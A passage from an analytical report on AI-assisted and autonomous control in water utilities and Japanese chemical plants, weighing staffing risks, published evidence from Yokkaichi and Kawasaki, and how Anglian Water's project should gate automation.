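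Operators are there largely for the worst hour, so average savings are a poor guide to staffing. In Softwire's figures for Northumbrian Water, the tool would leave each of two operators with 50 items an hour at the peak instead of 200 alarms. If a company in that position removed one operator, the other would receive 100 items an hour, or about 17 every ten minutes, which is well into an alarm flood. If the tool then failed, that operator would receive 400 alarms an hour, or one every nine seconds.

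Cutting staff should therefore be a separate change with its own gate. The company should wait until the tool has been through at least one winter, then test the smaller team in the simulator with the tool switched off.

### From advice to direct control at Yokkaichi

Some plants have gone beyond supervised advice and let AI operate equipment. The best-documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR, which then owned the column, began the project with the control-system maker Yokogawa in August 2020. JSR's business there is now ENEOS Materials. Almost everything published about the results comes from Yokogawa and the column's owners, including Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored.

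Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers couldn't do this because changes in the weather kept upsetting the column. The companies prepared the AI in four steps:

1. The software learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers checked it against past and live data, including how it would have handled earlier problems. If they couldn't explain its behaviour, it went back for more training.
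3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommended settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. The software then set the valves directly.

Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, and the plant's alarms and the interlocks that block unsafe actions stayed active. Operators could stop the AI and return to normal control. Yokogawa (2022) adds that the companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

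The AI ran the column continuously for 35 days in January and February 2022. The companies report no manual takeovers and no substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) says that over almost a year, the AI used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. According to Control Global, the AI has run for more than four years without model-related problems.

By the rule of three, 840 hours without a takeover show only that takeovers are probably rarer than one every 280 hours, or about 12 days. Four years without "model-related problems" would be much stronger evidence, putting the upper limit at about one takeover every 16 months, provided that the term covers every time an operator had to step in. The companies don't define it.

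The 35 days were also less smooth than the summary suggests. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The answers they received may partly explain why there were no takeovers. Operators should be able to stop such a system before phoning anyone.

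Yokogawa's accounts also disagree about drift. Its 2023 announcement says the same AI model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as proof of robustness. The later staff interviews say that a new version, modified using data from the first run, started in April 2022 after the shutdown. If the second account is right, the year of stable operation shows that careful retraining worked, but doesn't show that the original model could cope with an altered plant.

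### Larger units at Kawasaki

ENEOS Corporation, part of the same group, developed a separate system with the AI company Preferred Networks for its Kawasaki refinery. The software predicts future sensor readings from past and simulated data and adjusts the valves accordingly.

| Unit | Period | Factors controlled or monitored | Valves adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene extraction | Two-day trial, announced in December 2021 | 25 | 12 |
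| Butadiene extraction | Continuous since January 2023 | 13 | 9 |
| Crude oil distillation | Continuous since January 2024 | 24 | 13 |

The trial figures come from Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021). The butadiene system controlled less in continuous use than in the trial. The companies don't say why, but they may have narrowed the task as a precaution. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) claims better economy and efficiency than manual operation, and ENEOS (2024) claims greater stability and efficiency for the crude oil unit, but neither quantifies the improvement.

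The intended safeguards in the 2021 case record let the AI's output go straight to the plant, but only within a safe range, while people monitor it and separate interlocks remain in place. The system should also signal "unknown field" when conditions fall outside its training, and the developers aimed to limit how often it misclassified conditions as familiar. An alarm tool could use the same signal to withhold a diagnosis during an unfamiliar alarm flood. None of the companies' announcements reports how well the signal works.

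These cases are encouraging for automatic control of a steady process, but they provide little evidence about alarm tools. The AI at the Yokkaichi column made an adjustment every 15 minutes, or 3,360 in 35 days, and any mistake soon showed in the liquid level. The water company, by contrast, has about four critical events a month and may not discover for weeks that one was missed.

### Anglian Water's Safe Smart Systems

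Anglian Water's project, which aims to control a water network automatically, is still far less proven. *Safe Smart Systems*, its page on the Ofwat innovation fund's site, lists a £7.5 million award and describes the work as the first steps towards autonomous control. The test area is around Ely and Newmarket. *How smart sensors will keep the taps flowing*, an IoT Insider article by the company's innovation lead, explains that the project uses five pressure monitors per district instead of one to locate leaks more exactly. The eventual goal is for the system to isolate a broken pipe and reroute the water by itself. He says data quality is a major challenge because some of the infrastructure dates from a time when staff drew asset records by hand.

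The Innovation Fund's *July 2025* (2025) update says the first operational users are expected to receive notices of anomalies and recommended responses, and to carry out some responses remotely. The October 2024 update used the same words. The project was due to finish in August 2025, but its public reports give no measured results, such as how many leaks the system found or how often its advice was wrong. Utility Week's *Innovation Award*, which the project won in 2023, praised its ambitions. In a different project covered by the July 2025 update, Severn Trent reports that AI pump schedules cut sewage spills by over 20%, but only in simulation.

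Anglian Water writes that responses will become increasingly automated "as trust in the data and technology increases over time". Trust is a poor criterion for automating a response, since operators can come to trust a tool whose misses they haven't noticed. Closing the wrong valve could cut off a hospital, so each response needs to pass its own check before it is automated. The company could begin with one that is easy to reverse, such as a small pressure adjustment within fixed limits, and have operators approve it by hand through a full winter, as operators at Yokkaichi did for six months.
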